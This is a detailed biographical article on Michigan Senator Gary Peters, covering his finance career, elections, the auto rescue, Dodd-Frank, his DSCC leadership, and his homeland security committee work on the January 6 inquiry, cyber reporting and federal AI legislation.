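# Gary Peters: career of the Michigan senator who chaired the Senate homeland security committee

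## Education, finance, the Navy Reserve and Michigan office, 1980–2008

Gary Peters, born in Pontiac, Michigan, on December 1, 1958, is a Democrat who has represented Michigan in the US Senate since January 2015. He served in the US House of Representatives from January 2009 to January 2015. From February 2021 to January 2025 he chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC), which oversees the Department of Homeland Security and the workings of federal agencies. Over almost the same period he led the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC), which recruits and funds the party's Senate candidates. He is now HSGAC's ranking member, the most senior minority-party senator on the committee. He did not run again in 2026, and his term ends on January 3, 2027.

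Peters was 50 when he entered Congress. He had spent most of his working life until then selling and managing investments, and he held several public offices in Michigan during and after that career.

### Degrees and a career in finance

Peters's father taught in the public schools, and his mother was a nurse's aide who became a union steward. Peters earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Alma College in 1980 and joined the brokerage Merrill Lynch the same year. *About Gary*, from his Senate office, emphasizes that he earned his later degrees while working, and the dates in his official congressional biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *PETERS, Gary C*, support this. He completed an MBA in finance at the University of Detroit (1984) and a law degree at Wayne State University (1989) during his nine years at Merrill Lynch. He finished a master's in philosophy at Michigan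 State University in 2007, while running the state lottery, and a master's in political science at Wayne State in 2020, while serving as a US senator.

Peters's philosophy degree focused on the ethics of development, the study of what should count as progress for a society and who may fairly bear its costs. In 2023, he held a Senate hearing on the philosophy of AI.

Peters began at Merrill Lynch as a financial consultant in Rochester, north of Detroit. In 1984, when he was in his mid-twenties, the company made him a resident manager, one of the youngest it had ever appointed, according to the State of Michigan's *Governor Granholm Appoints Former Senator State Lottery Commissioner* (2003). He left as an assistant vice president in 1989 for Paine Webber (later UBS PaineWebber), where he was a branch manager and vice president until 2003. From 1990 he also arbitrated disputes between investors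 and brokers for the National Association of Securities Dealers and the New York Stock Exchange. In the early 1990s he taught part-time at Oakland University and Wayne State.

Peters worked for the brokerage Paine Webber throughout his eight years in the Michigan Senate, from 1995 to 2002. The State of Michigan's *Legislator Details* lists him during that time as the Democrats' vice chair on the Senate Finance Committee, his party's lead seat. The official biographies list both jobs without indicating how he divided his time between them.

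### The Navy Reserve

Peters joined the Navy Reserve in 1993, at 34. He was an officer in the Supply Corps, which handles stores and purchasing, and served as an assistant supply officer in units at Selfridge Air National Guard Base, near Detroit. One of them was Naval Mobile Construction Battalion 26, part of the Seabees, the Navy's construction force, which builds bases and airfields and trains to defend them. Peters earned the Seabee combat warfare qualification and rose to lieutenant commander.

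Peters served for a time in the Persian Gulf in support of Operation Southern Watch, the American-led patrol of the no-fly zone over southern Iraq. He left the Reserve in 2000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he "volunteered again for drilling status", according to his office, and later served overseas again.

Sources disagree about when Peters left the Navy Reserve. The congressional biography lists his service as 1993 to 2000 and 2001 to 2005. The Michigan Military and Veterans Hall of Honor's *Gary C. Peters* puts his honorable discharge in 2008, and *Senator Gary Peters*, a profile from the veterans' political group VoteVets, gives a single span of 1993–2008. None of them explains the three-year difference. Reservists can stop drilling and stay on the rolls for some time before a formal discharge, so one guess is that he may have last drilled in 2005 and been formally discharged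 in 2008.

### Rochester Hills and the state senate

Peters lost his first race, for the Michigan Senate, in 1990. A year later he won a seat on the city council of Rochester Hills, a suburb in Oakland County, where he chaired the solid waste committee and was vice chair of the budget and finance committee. He ran for the state senate again in November 1994 and won. His district, the 14th, included Pontiac, Southfield, Oak Park and neighboring suburbs. He kept the seat easily, winning re-election with 65.5 percent of the vote, according to *Electoral history of Gary Peters*.

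Democrats were the minority in the Michigan Senate. Peters chaired their caucus and was their lead member on the education, finance, judiciary and natural resources committees, which gave him a say in bills but no power to schedule them. His best-known law from those years banned new oil and gas wells under the state's Great Lakes waters, except in a state energy emergency. Governor John Engler, a Republican, let it become law without his signature.

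His Senate office credits him with more bills "signed into law than any other member of his party" during his eight years in the state legislature, but gives no number. The claim is plausible, since he chaired his caucus and served the full eight years that Michigan's term limits allowed. However, it compares him only with other Democrats, who were in the minority, and a count of bills gives a technical fix the same weight as a drilling ban. Taken literally, it would also exclude the drilling ban, which became law without a signature.

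### The 2002 race for attorney general

Term limits required Peters to leave the state senate at the end of 2002. He ran for governor that year, then switched to the race for attorney general and became the Democratic nominee. His chances looked good because Democrats had held the office for half a century, and Jennifer Granholm, who was leaving it to become governor, had won it in 1998 with about 52 percent of the vote. His Republican opponent was Mike Cox, a homicide prosecutor from Wayne County.

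Cox won by 5,200 votes, 1,499,066 to 1,493,866, a margin of 0.17 percent of all votes cast. It was Michigan's closest statewide contest since the 1950 governor's race.

The result took weeks to settle. In mid-November, when unofficial totals had Cox ahead by about 6,400 votes, Peters's campaign argued that some precincts had misreported their numbers. According to The State News' *Peters considers seeking recount* (2002), the campaign cited a Dearborn precinct that had dropped a digit and recorded 96 votes for Peters instead of 396. Those 300 votes equal about 6 percent of the final gap, but they probably could not have narrowed it further because the correction came before the state certified its totals.

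State law required an automatic recount only if the margin was 2,000 votes or fewer, so Peters would have had to request one, at $10 a precinct. A full recount would have cost about $58,000, which implies some 5,800 precincts. To win, he needed a net shift of a little under one vote per precinct, equivalent to 18 more undetected mistakes the size of Dearborn's, all against him. Counting errors usually fall on both sides. Bill Ballenger, who edited the newsletter *Inside Michigan Politics*, rated the chances as "very, very meager". Before the end of the month, Peters decided not to request a recount.

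It is less clear why Peters lost. In Michigan Public's *Peters runs for Senate* (2013), the commentator Jack Lessenberry blamed the defeat "in large part" on Peters, who he thought had run "a terrible campaign". Lessenberry was writing eleven years later and gave no particulars. Minor candidates may also have contributed to the loss. The Democratic share fell by 3.4 points from 1998, but the Republican share rose by only one point. The other 2.4 points, about fourteen times the margin of defeat, went to minor candidates, including a Green. Nobody can know how those voters would have split in a two-way race, but the contest was close enough that either a better campaign or fewer candidates could have changed the result.

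### The Michigan Lottery

Peters served briefly in 2003 as chief administrative officer of the state's bureau of investments before Granholm appointed him lottery commissioner on April 9 of that year. The commissioner runs a state bureau that works like a consumer business. He sets its policy and long-range plans, is responsible for the honesty of its games, and works with legislators on lottery bills. The bureau also licenses charity bingo and raffles. By the end of Peters's tenure, it was selling $2.3 billion of tickets a year through about 11,000 shops and bars. Of each dollar, roughly 57 cents went to players as prizes, 7 cents to retailers, and 32 cents to the School Aid Fund, which pays for Michigan's public schools.

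His office says that in these years he "consistently raised record amounts of money" for the State School Aid Fund. The State of Michigan's *State School Aid Fund by Source of Revenue 1992-93 to 2006-2007* can be used to check that claim. The record he inherited was $621.1 million, set in 1999.

| Fiscal year (to September 30) | Lottery payment to the School Aid Fund | Change on the year before | Peters's part |
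|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $613.5 million | +4.5% | None |
| 2003 | $586.0 million | −4.5% | In charge from April 9 |
| 2004 | $644.9 million | +10.0% | Full year; record |
| 2005 | $667.6 million | +3.5% | Full year; record |
| 2006 | $688.0 million | +3.1% | Full year; record |
| 2007 | $748.9 million | +8.8% | Left in August; record |

The claim holds for four of the five years he served all or part of. The exception is 2003, when payments fell, and he started halfway through that year.

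Most of the growth in the lottery's payments to schools came from new games. In October 2003 the lottery put Club Keno, a numbers game with a drawing every few minutes, into bars and restaurants. It raised $57 million for schools in its first year, according to the State of Michigan's *Lottery Contributes Record Setting $644.5 Million to School Aid Fund* (2004). That was nearly all of the year's increase, and without it the 2004 payment would have fallen short of the 1999 record. The jump in 2007 has a similar explanation. Ticket sales rose by $130 million, of which new raffles brought in $56 million and further growth in Club Keno $67 million, according to the Michigan Lottery's *2007 Annual Report*. One of the raffles sold tickets at $50 each, a price no other state had tried.

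How much credit Peters deserves for this depends on which years are compared. The 2007 payment was 21 percent higher than the 1999 payment, an increase of about 2.4 percent a year, which was no faster than inflation. From the low point in 2003, however, the payment grew 28 percent in four years. After he left, it fell to $724.5 million in 2009, according to the Michigan Lottery's *Comprehensive Annual Financial Report*, but by then Michigan's unemployment rate had reached 15 percent, which no commissioner could have done much about.

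According to the lottery's own 2007 report, it also contributed only about 6 percent of what the state spent on schools, enough to run them for just over 11 days of a 180-day year.

### The Central Michigan University dispute

In April 2007 Central Michigan University (CMU), in Mount Pleasant, named Peters to its Griffin Endowed Chair in American Government. The chair is named after Robert Griffin, a former Republican senator. Bill Ballenger, who had doubted the recount, held it before Peters. The announcement, which the blogger scottyurb (2007) reposted in *Gary Peters named new Griffin Endowed Chair at CMU*, listed the duties as two political science seminars and two public forums a year.

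By June, Peters was in Washington, considering a run for the US House. Duran and Whittington (2007), in *Michigan*, reported that national Democrats hoped he would quit the university job before he started it. He kept the job, and in August he left the lottery, declared his candidacy and began teaching.

A conservative student, Dennis Lennox, founded Students Against Gary Peters and demanded that Peters "pick between Congress and campus". Lennox followed him with a video camera, filed records requests for his emails and asked state senators to withhold any increase in CMU's funding. In February 2008, Lennox and Saulius Anuzis, the chairman of the Michigan Republican Party, set up a seven-foot milk carton on campus with Peters's face on it as a missing person, as Central Michigan Life reported in *Lennox 'looking' for Peters* (2008).

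CMU paid Peters $65,000 a year, and he drove 130 miles from the Detroit suburbs once a week to teach one class. The protesters argued that the university was in effect subsidizing his campaign, since the salary supported him on the days he spent raising money in Oakland County. Lennox added that the contract required Peters to give CMU his primary commitment, according to Central Michigan Life's *Lennox seeks funding delay* (2008).

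Peters responded in an interview carried by CBS News' *Student Hounds Prof. Running For Office*. He said that the job was part-time and privately funded, and that "people who run for public office still need to pay the bills." The private funding answers the complaint that taxpayers were supporting a candidate. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about time, because a salary that leaves most of the week free helps a campaign whoever pays it, though CMU had designed the chair to be part-time. James Hill, a political science professor who had backed the appointment, later said in Central Michigan Life's *Political candidacy policy passed in 2008 still has opposition from CMU union* (2012) that Peters put in as much effort as the chairs who came after him.

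Lennox also attacked the hiring itself in a 2009 opinion piece for Central Michigan Life, *Do not trust faculty with Griffin Chair*. He alleged that the department had wanted a Democrat and never seriously considered anyone else. He quoted Pamela Gates, the dean at the time, as objecting that the choice put the post "into a partisan political light". This account comes from an open opponent, but if the quotation is accurate, unease about the choice extended beyond campus Republicans.

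The university responded to the protest by barring Lennox from filming anyone on campus without permission. The ACLU of Michigan told CMU's president in *University's Absolute Ban on Videotaping Without Permission is Unconstitutional* (2007) that he had to let people film public figures in public places. CMU also brought disciplinary charges against Lennox over how he had handed out flyers and newsletters, according to *Central Michigan Student Files FERPA Complaint after Prolonged Strife with Administration* by FIRE, a campus free-speech group that had sided with him in an earlier dispute.

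There seems to have been less to object to in his teaching. One student told the campus paper, Central Michigan Life, that Peters "never pushed his policies or views" when the class asked about his campaign (*Griffin position still in limbo*, 2008). His win in November 2008, halfway through a three-year contract, left CMU with 22 students on the list for a spring course he would not be there to teach. The new dean, Gary Shapiro, promised that Peters would "not get a golden parachute" or any pay for time when he was not teaching.

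A month later CMU's trustees adopted a rule that any employee running for office must file a statement from their superiors that the campaign would not interfere with their work. Central Michigan Life's *Political candidacy OK'd despite Hill's argument* (2008) reported that President Michael Rao denied Lennox's protest had influenced the rule. A union representing CMU's office staff sued, but the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against it on the main point in *International Union v Central Michigan University Trustees* (2012). The judges held that the rule governed only what employees did at work and left them free to campaign in their own time.

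## Winning seats in Congress, 2008–2024

Peters won all five of his federal general elections, beginning with the House race that cut short his teaching at CMU. He won by less than three percentage points in 2010 and 2020. In 2012, the Democratic primary was harder for him than the general election.

| Year | Seat | Main opponent | Share of the vote | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | House, 9th district | Joe Knollenberg (R) | 52%–43% | 33,524 |
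| 2010 | House, 9th district | Rocky Raczkowski (R) | 49.8%–47.2% | 6,405 |
| 2012 primary | House, 14th district | Hansen Clarke (D) | 47.0%–35.2% | 10,383 |
| 2012 | House, 14th district | John Hauler (R) | 82.3%–15.6% | 219,055 |
| 2014 | Senate | Terri Lynn Land (R) | 54.6%–41.3% | 414,737 |
| 2020 | Senate | John James (R) | 49.9%–48.2% | 92,335 |

### The 2008 race against Joe Knollenberg

The 9th district covered most of Oakland County, the affluent suburbs north of Detroit. Knollenberg was in his eighth term, but the district had been becoming less Republican. President George W. Bush carried it by only 6,000 votes in 2004, according to Roll Call's *Democrats Gain in Michigan and Ohio* (2008), and in 2006 Knollenberg nearly lost to a former radio host who had spent almost nothing. To win, a Democrat needed the Democrats' growing base and some of Bush's suburban voters.

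Peters attacked Knollenberg for his closeness to the Bush administration. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee funded Peters heavily, while its Republican counterpart canceled advertising for Knollenberg in the last weeks, according to O'Brien in *Knollenberg Falls in Southeast Michigan District*. Parties tend to cancel ads in races they expect to lose, so the cancellation was probably more a result of Knollenberg's trouble than a cause of it.

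Republicans blamed what *Ready To Serve* (Sklar, 2008) called "a perfect political storm" of Bush's unpopularity, the economy, Barack Obama's popularity and John McCain's decision to stop campaigning in Michigan. This explanation has some merit. Obama won Oakland County by 15 points, and Peters won the part of the county in his district by nine.

### The auto rescue

Chrysler had its headquarters in Peters's new district, and by the time he took office in January 2009 it and General Motors were surviving on emergency federal loans. Obama appointed a task force in February to decide what to do with the two companies. At the end of March he gave Chrysler another month of support, during which it had to reach agreements with its lenders and a partner, the Italian carmaker Fiat.

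The lenders were a serious obstacle because the rescue required them to accept much less than they were owed. Their loans were secured, so they had first claim on Chrysler's assets if it closed. On April 1 Peters wrote to the heads of the four banks that held most of this debt, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and asked them to negotiate in good faith. In his office's *Congressman Peters Statement on Chrysler Debt Holder Counteroffer* (2009), he complained that the lenders were still asking for far more than the debt was worth. It was trading at about 15 cents on the dollar, and the ratings agency Moody's expected lenders to recover 20 cents in a liquidation.

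The main banks agreed to a deal by April 28. In his office's *Congressman Peters Statement on Chrysler/Debt Holder Agreement* (2009), Peters pointed out that they had not been taking part in negotiations when he first wrote to them. His letters may have helped, but the Treasury probably had more influence, because it controlled the rescue money and made the banks two offers that month.

Some smaller lenders still refused, and on April 30 Chrysler filed for bankruptcy, which Peters had tried to prevent. He told The Hill, in *Chrysler's congressman*, that hedge funds had held out while everyone else made concessions, and that he had spoken to Obama before the president announced the filing. The bankruptcy went better than he had feared. A new Chrysler, run by Fiat, emerged in June and paid off its debt in 2011, six years early. Peters then invited McCain, who had opposed the bailout, to see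 the recovery, according to Michigan Public's *Congressman Peters invites McCain to see auto recovery himself* (2011). Despite the early repayment, the Treasury put its overall loss on Chrysler at about $1.3 billion.

In his farewell speech to the Senate in December 2026, Peters recalled Chrysler's chief executive telling him that the company faced liquidation without help. He said he then worked with the administration "to ensure that Chrysler was part of the auto rescue package" (Daily Press, *Sen. Gary Peters bids farewell to Senate*, 2026). Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called Peters the "single most effective person" in fighting those who wanted to let Detroit's carmakers go bankrupt.

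Chrysler's place in the rescue was in doubt because Obama's advisers disagreed about whether the company was worth saving. The letters and the call with Obama show that Peters lobbied hard and had access to the president, but not that he changed the president's decision. Frank was praising a fellow Democrat who sat on Frank's committee. It seems fair to call Peters one of Chrysler's most active advocates in Congress, but "ensure" is probably too strong.

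### The Dodd-Frank conference committee

Peters also served on the Financial Services Committee, which wrote the House's response to the 2008 financial crisis. The House passed its bill in December 2009, and the Senate passed a different one in May 2010. When this happens, the two chambers can appoint a conference committee, a temporary panel of members from both, to negotiate a single text. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must sign the result, and the House and Senate then vote on it without amending it. Members of the panel can therefore change details of the bill when few other members can.

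House Speaker Nancy Pelosi put Peters on the conference committee for the Wall Street reform bill in June 2010. His office attributed the choice to his 22 years as an investment adviser and his work on the House bill, and said such an appointment was rare for a first-term member. The list from Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Names House Democratic Conferees to Advance Historic Wall Street Reform Legislation* (2010), also includes Mary Jo Kilroy of Ohio, another first-term member. His House office's *Press Kit* later described him as "one of just 10 House Democrats" on the panel. Pelosi's list has 20, but 10 of them could negotiate only the parts of the bill that concerned their own committees.

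The provision most clearly tied to Peters dealt with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as steel, a currency or an interest rate. Banks had made disastrous bets with them, but manufacturers use them to hedge, or protect themselves against price changes. The new rules would require many users of derivatives to set aside more money to cover possible losses. The House and Senate bills both exempted companies that were hedging against changes in the cost of energy or raw materials.

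That left a problem for Ford, which lends money to car buyers through a subsidiary, Ford Credit, whose main risks are changes in interest rates and exchange rates. Peters's amendment extended the exemption to such "captive" finance companies when they were hedging a real business risk. His office said in *Peters Secures Key Provisions; Final Vote on Historic Legislation to Protect Economy* (2010) that the rules would otherwise have cost Ford and Ford Credit $2.5 billion over five years, but it did not explain the estimate. Some Democrats wanted to give the manufacturers only two more years, according to a news report reposted by AutoTalk, but Peters argued that the manufacturers "aren't speculating."

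The House accepted Peters's amendment to make large financial institutions repay any losses from the 2008 bailout, but the Senate's negotiators rejected it. The committee did adopt his method of collecting the money, but used it to cover the cost of closing failed firms in the future. The committee finished on June 25 after a 20-hour session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional negotiators wrap up work on financial reform legislation*. Obama signed the bill, known as the Dodd-Frank Act, the next month.

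### Re-election in 2010

Neither achievement made Peters's seat safe. Unemployment around Detroit was still high in the fall of 2010, and Sabato's Crystal Ball, an election forecasting newsletter, predicted the race would depend on how voters saw Obama's economic plan, which Peters had supported. His Republican opponent, Rocky Raczkowski, had strong ties to the Tea Party, the conservative movement against government spending.

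Peters won reelection in 2010 by 6,405 votes, less than a fifth of his margin two years earlier. At midnight the race was still too close to call, and he told supporters it had been a very bad night for many fellow Democrats, Michigan Public reported in *Still waiting in the 9th district* (2010). Republicans took control of the House in that election, so Peters spent his remaining four years there in the minority.

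### The 2012 choice of district

Michigan's population fell between 2000 and 2010, so the state lost a House seat. Republicans controlled redistricting and broke up Peters's district. The new map put his home in a new 9th district with Sander Levin, a Democrat who had been in Congress since 1983 and had already represented most of the district's voters.

Peters chose to run in the new 14th district rather than challenge Levin or leave the House. The district zigzagged for 75 miles from Detroit to Pontiac and was more than 60 percent black, according to The Washington Times (2012). He had to face another sitting Democrat, Hansen Clarke of Detroit, but Clarke was in his first term and had a much weaker claim to the district than Levin had to his.

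"Over half of the new 14th District are places that I've represented," Peters said in CBS News' *Peters To Challenge Clarke In Congressional Race*. That included both his House district and his old state senate seat. In their current House seats, he and Clarke represented about equal shares of the new district, according to Inside Elections' *Fireworks, But No Surprises in Michigan, Missouri and Washington House Primaries*.

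Clarke argued that a resident of suburban Bloomfield Township could not adequately represent Detroit. Peters answered with the slogan "One Greater Detroit". Cwiek (2012) reported in *Peters tops Clarke in race for new "Greater Detroit" Congressional district* that Peters emphasized his ties to Obama and won endorsements from city leaders, clergy and unions. Duran and Whittington reported that he paid particular attention to black churches and raised almost three times as much money as Clarke.

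Peters won the August primary with 47 percent of the vote to Clarke's 35. Brenda Lawrence, the mayor of Southfield, took 13 percent. Her 11,644 votes slightly exceeded the gap between the two congressmen, but Clarke would have needed nearly all of them to win, and many of her voters probably lived in suburbs where Peters was strong.

The district was so Democratic that the general election was a formality. Peters became Detroit's first white congressman in decades, and Cwiek noted that nobody from outside the city had represented it before. By the following spring he was preparing to run for the Senate. Michigan Public's *14th District follies* (2013) pointed out that he and his supporters had spent nearly $2 million to win a district where he did not live.

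### The Senate races of 2014 and 2020

Senator Carl Levin, Sander's brother, announced in 2013 that he would retire. Peters ran for the seat and had to appeal to voters far beyond the Detroit area, where he had built his career. Levin and Michigan's other senator, Debbie Stabenow, endorsed him, and no other Democrat entered the primary.

Several polls in early 2014 showed Peters trailing his Republican opponent in the general election, former Michigan secretary of state Terri Lynn Land, one of them by eight points. Her campaign then faltered, and she rarely appeared in public after a bad encounter with reporters in May. The candidates never debated. Peters led consistently from September, helped by a Democratic group that spent almost $3.2 million on ads against Land, and her party had largely given up on her by October.

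Peters won by 13.3 points and was the only new Democrat elected to the Senate the year his party lost its majority there. Michigan re-elected its Republican governor, Rick Snyder, on the same day. Many people must have voted for both men, so the size of Peters's win reflects Land's candidacy at least as much as Michigan's politics.

In 2020 his margin shrank to 1.7 points. He received about a million more votes than in 2014, because turnout is much higher in presidential years, but the Republican vote grew by 1.35 million. John James, a businessman and Iraq War veteran, was also a stronger opponent than Land. He had run against Stabenow two years earlier and done better than expected, so voters already knew him.

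Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in Michigan by 2.8 points, which suggests that most of the drop in Peters's margin from 2014 came from a polarized electorate in a closely divided state. Peters's margin was about one point smaller than Biden's, and that difference is most likely to reflect the two Senate candidates. Peters got some 69,000 fewer votes than Biden, while James got nearly as many as Trump.

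The result seemed surprisingly close partly because the polls had shown James further behind. Two averages of the final polls gave Peters 49.8 percent, almost exactly what he got, but they had James at 42 or 44 percent instead of 48. Either undecided voters mostly chose James or the polls missed some of his supporters. James said he had been "cheated" and did not concede for three weeks.

Less than a month before the 2020 election, Peters disclosed that his first wife needed an emergency abortion in the 1980s, when a wanted pregnancy failed at four months. He was the first sitting senator to speak publicly about such an experience in his own family.

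### Running the party's Senate campaigns

In January 2021, soon after his narrow win, Peters became chair of the DSCC. The chair helps decide whom to recruit and which races get the committee's money. Election results are only a rough measure of how well the chair did, because candidates run their own campaigns and outside groups spend large sums that the committee does not control.

The Senate was split 50–50 going into the 2022 elections, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking ties for the Democrats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and a net loss of one would have ended the Democrats' majority. Instead, they held all their seats and gained one in Pennsylvania with John Fetterman's win. In Wisconsin, the Republican Ron Johnson won re-election by about one point.

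Democrats treated this as a triumph, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, praised Peters and kept him in the job for a second cycle. Nobody had led the committee for two cycles in a row since Schumer himself, in 2006 and 2008. Democrats also benefited from the Supreme Court's decision that June to end the constitutional right to abortion, which energized their voters, and from the Republicans' nomination of several weak candidates. Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader, had publicly worried about "candidate quality" before the election.

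The 2024 map was much worse for Democrats, who, with their independent allies, were defending 23 of the 34 seats. They lost four, in West Virginia, Montana, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and gained none, which gave Republicans a 53–47 majority and ended Peters's chairmanship of HSGAC.

One criticism is that the DSCC spent money in the wrong states. In September it announced that it would spend millions on advertising in Texas and Florida, where Democrats then lost by more than eight and twelve points respectively. Senator Bob Casey lost Pennsylvania by only about 15,000 votes, and more money there might have saved him. But holding his seat would not have saved the majority. Democrats had almost no chance in West Virginia once Joe Manchin retired, and without that seat they could hold at most 50. After Trump won, his vice president would break ties for the Republicans. Democrats could therefore keep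 control only by winning a Republican seat, which makes the spending in Texas and Florida look less foolish than the results suggest.

The better defense of Peters's second cycle is that Democratic Senate candidates generally did better than Harris, the presidential nominee. They won in Arizona, Nevada, Wisconsin and Michigan, all of which Trump carried. Two senators who lost also ran well ahead of her. Sherrod Brown lost Ohio by less than four points to her eleven, and Jon Tester lost Montana by seven to her twenty.

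## Chairing the homeland security committee and writing AI law, 2019–2025

Peters became HSGAC's ranking member in January 2019, when Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, was chair. Peters took over as chair in February 2021, after Democrats won control of the Senate. The chair decides which hearings the committee holds, who testifies and which bills come up for a vote. The chair also directs the committee's investigators and can subpoena witnesses if the ranking member doesn't object or the committee votes for it.

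A chair has much less control over a bill once it leaves the committee. The majority leader decides which bills get time on the Senate floor. A senator can instead ask the chamber to pass a bill by unanimous consent, but any other senator can block that. The House must then pass the same text. Small bills therefore often become law as part of a larger bill, such as a government funding bill or the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress reliably passes every year.

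### The January 6 inquiry and the cyber reporting law

Peters's first major inquiry as chair looked at why security failed at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. HSGAC ran it with the Senate Rules Committee, and the leaders of both parties on both committees approved the joint staff report, *Examining the U.S. Capitol Attack*, that June. Investigators found that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had issued no bulletin warning of violence at the Capitol. The Capitol Police's own intelligence unit had seen online posts about storming the building but never told commanders everything it knew. One platoon could not reach its riot shields because they were on a locked bus. The National Guard began to arrive at 5:20 p.m., nearly three hours after the Defense Department received the request for help.

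That delay was partly because the Capitol Police chief needed a board's approval to call in the Guard. In December 2021, Congress allowed the chief to do so in emergencies without that approval. The inquiry kept Republican support partly because it stuck to security and left out President Trump's role. Peters's staff published a second report, *Planned in Plain Sight*, in 2023 without the Republicans. It covered the tips that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had received in advance, including one that members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, were coming to Washington to kill people.

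The cyber reporting law was a response to the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line, in May 2021. Peters and Rob Portman of Ohio, then the ranking member, wrote a bill requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left it out of the defense bill that December. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on March 1, 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Congress then put the reporting rules into a government funding bill that President Biden signed on March 15. The Justice Department had objected that the reports would not go directly to the FBI.

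Companies don't have to report until CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 that it expected to cover about 316,000 organizations, but it missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it.

### Five AI laws

Peters's AI laws deal with federal agencies and the people who work for them. None regulates private developers.

| Law | What it requires | How it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Report Act | The Department of Homeland Security must report yearly, for five years, on forged video, audio and images | In the defense bill passed in December 2020; law on January 1, 2021, after Congress overrode Trump's veto |
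| AI in Government Act | The White House budget office must tell agencies how to use AI | In a government funding bill signed in December 2020 |
| AI Scholarship-for-Service Act | Scholarships for AI students who agree to work in government | In the CHIPS and Science Act, signed in August 2022 |
| AI Training Act | Yearly AI training for federal purchasing staff | Standalone bill signed in October 2022 |
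| Advancing American AI Act | Agencies must keep public lists of how they use AI; the budget office must address privacy and civil rights in its guidance | In the defense bill signed in December 2022 |

HSGAC's *ICYMI* (2023) excerpts a Politico profile that credits Peters with all five. That is generous for the first two. Both went through HSGAC while he was ranking member, but Portman introduced the deepfake bill and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the AI in Government Act.

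The training law was the only one to pass on its own. Peters introduced it on July 29, 2021, and his committee approved it six days later, according to ProPublica's *S.2551*. It reached the Senate's calendar in October and passed by unanimous consent on December 18. The House took it up nine months later, on September 28, 2022, under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. It passed the next day, 393–29. Biden received and signed it on October 17, according to The Lobby News' *AI Training Act*, nearly 15 months after Peters introduced it.

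The training is for employees who manage programs, sign contracts, test systems, handle logistics or estimate costs. It must cover how AI works, what it can do for the government, and its risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The budget office must update it at least every two years, and the requirement expires after ten years. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* leaves out the Defense Department, which spends more on contracts than the rest of the government combined.

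Agencies did not always carry out these laws on time. The AI in Government Act gave the budget office 270 days, until September 2021, to issue its guidance, but the guidance came out in March 2024. According to the committee's summaries, witnesses at Peters's hearings in March and September 2023 urged the government to implement laws he had already passed.

### Four bills that stalled

Peters wrote four more ambitious AI bills in 2023 and 2024. HSGAC approved all of them, but none got a vote in the full Senate.

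| Bill | Main requirement | Committee vote | Reached the Senate calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Training Act | Yearly AI training for federal managers | 9–1, May 2023 | November 2023 |
| TAG Act | Notice and appeal when agencies use AI in important decisions | 10–1, June 2023 | August 2023 |
| AI LEAD Act | A chief AI officer at every agency | 10–2, July 2023 | September 2024 |
| PREPARED for AI Act | Risk checks and contract terms for AI that agencies buy | 8–3, July 2024 | December 2024 |

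The Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act would have affected the public most directly. Agencies would have had to tell people in plain language when they were dealing with certain automated systems, or when such a system had helped make an important decision about them. Anyone who thought the decision was wrong could have asked for a human to review it. The committee's report, *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023), describes algorithms in at least a dozen states that wrongly cut off Medicaid help to thousands of people with disabilities, and officials in at least one state who told applicants that the formula was a trade secret.

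Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who succeeded Portman as ranking member in 2023, cast the only vote against the bill. He said it would expand the federal bureaucracy, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at under $500,000, partly because it expected existing White House orders to meet most of the bill's requirements already. The estimate therefore weakens Paul's objection less than it appears to, and is a poor guide to what a working appeals system would cost.

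Paul's deeper objection was about censorship. He feared the new chief AI officers would be "the same people who think it's OK to take down constitutionally protected speech," The Washington Times (2023) reported. He wanted Congress to reconsider the posts after two years. Peters said two years was too short, and that he had already cut the bill's lifespan from ten years to just over five.

After negotiating with Paul, Peters added the risks of government censorship and surveillance to the managers' training bill, along with a provision letting Congress find out who had written the course, according to HSGAC's *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023). Paul then proposed an audit of all censorship and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security. His proposal failed, and he still voted against the bill.

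The PREPARED for AI Act was the largest of the four. It would have required agencies to test high-risk AI before using it, monitor it afterward, and include rules on data, privacy and reporting harm in their contracts. It would also have banned them from using AI to read emotions from faces or give people social scores. Peters narrowed the bill to focus on high-risk uses, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was not on the committee, cosponsored it. All seven Republicans on the committee opposed the bill, three in person and four by proxy, according to HSGAC's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024).

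The committee's report does not give the opponents' reasons. James Lankford of Oklahoma had cosponsored the TAG Act a year earlier but voted against PREPARED. PREPARED would have required much more of agencies, and that same month the Republican Party had adopted a platform promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so the bill's content and election-year politics may both have influenced the votes. Supporters planned to seek more Republican votes, according to JD Supra (2024), but the bill reached the Senate calendar less than three weeks before that Congress ended.

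Politico had expected the 2023 bills to pass, if at all, as part of a larger must-pass bill. That probably became harder when Paul replaced Portman, who had cosponsored Peters's bills, as ranking member. The negotiators who assemble the defense bill usually check with a committee's chair and ranking member before adding a measure from its jurisdiction, so a ranking member's opposition can matter far more than a single vote.

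The White House put much of what the four bills proposed into effect anyway. In October 2023, three months after HSGAC approved the AI LEAD Act, Biden ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Peters's bill probably did not prompt the order, since Biden had already said he was preparing executive action when the committee voted. In March 2024, guidance from the White House budget office added safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

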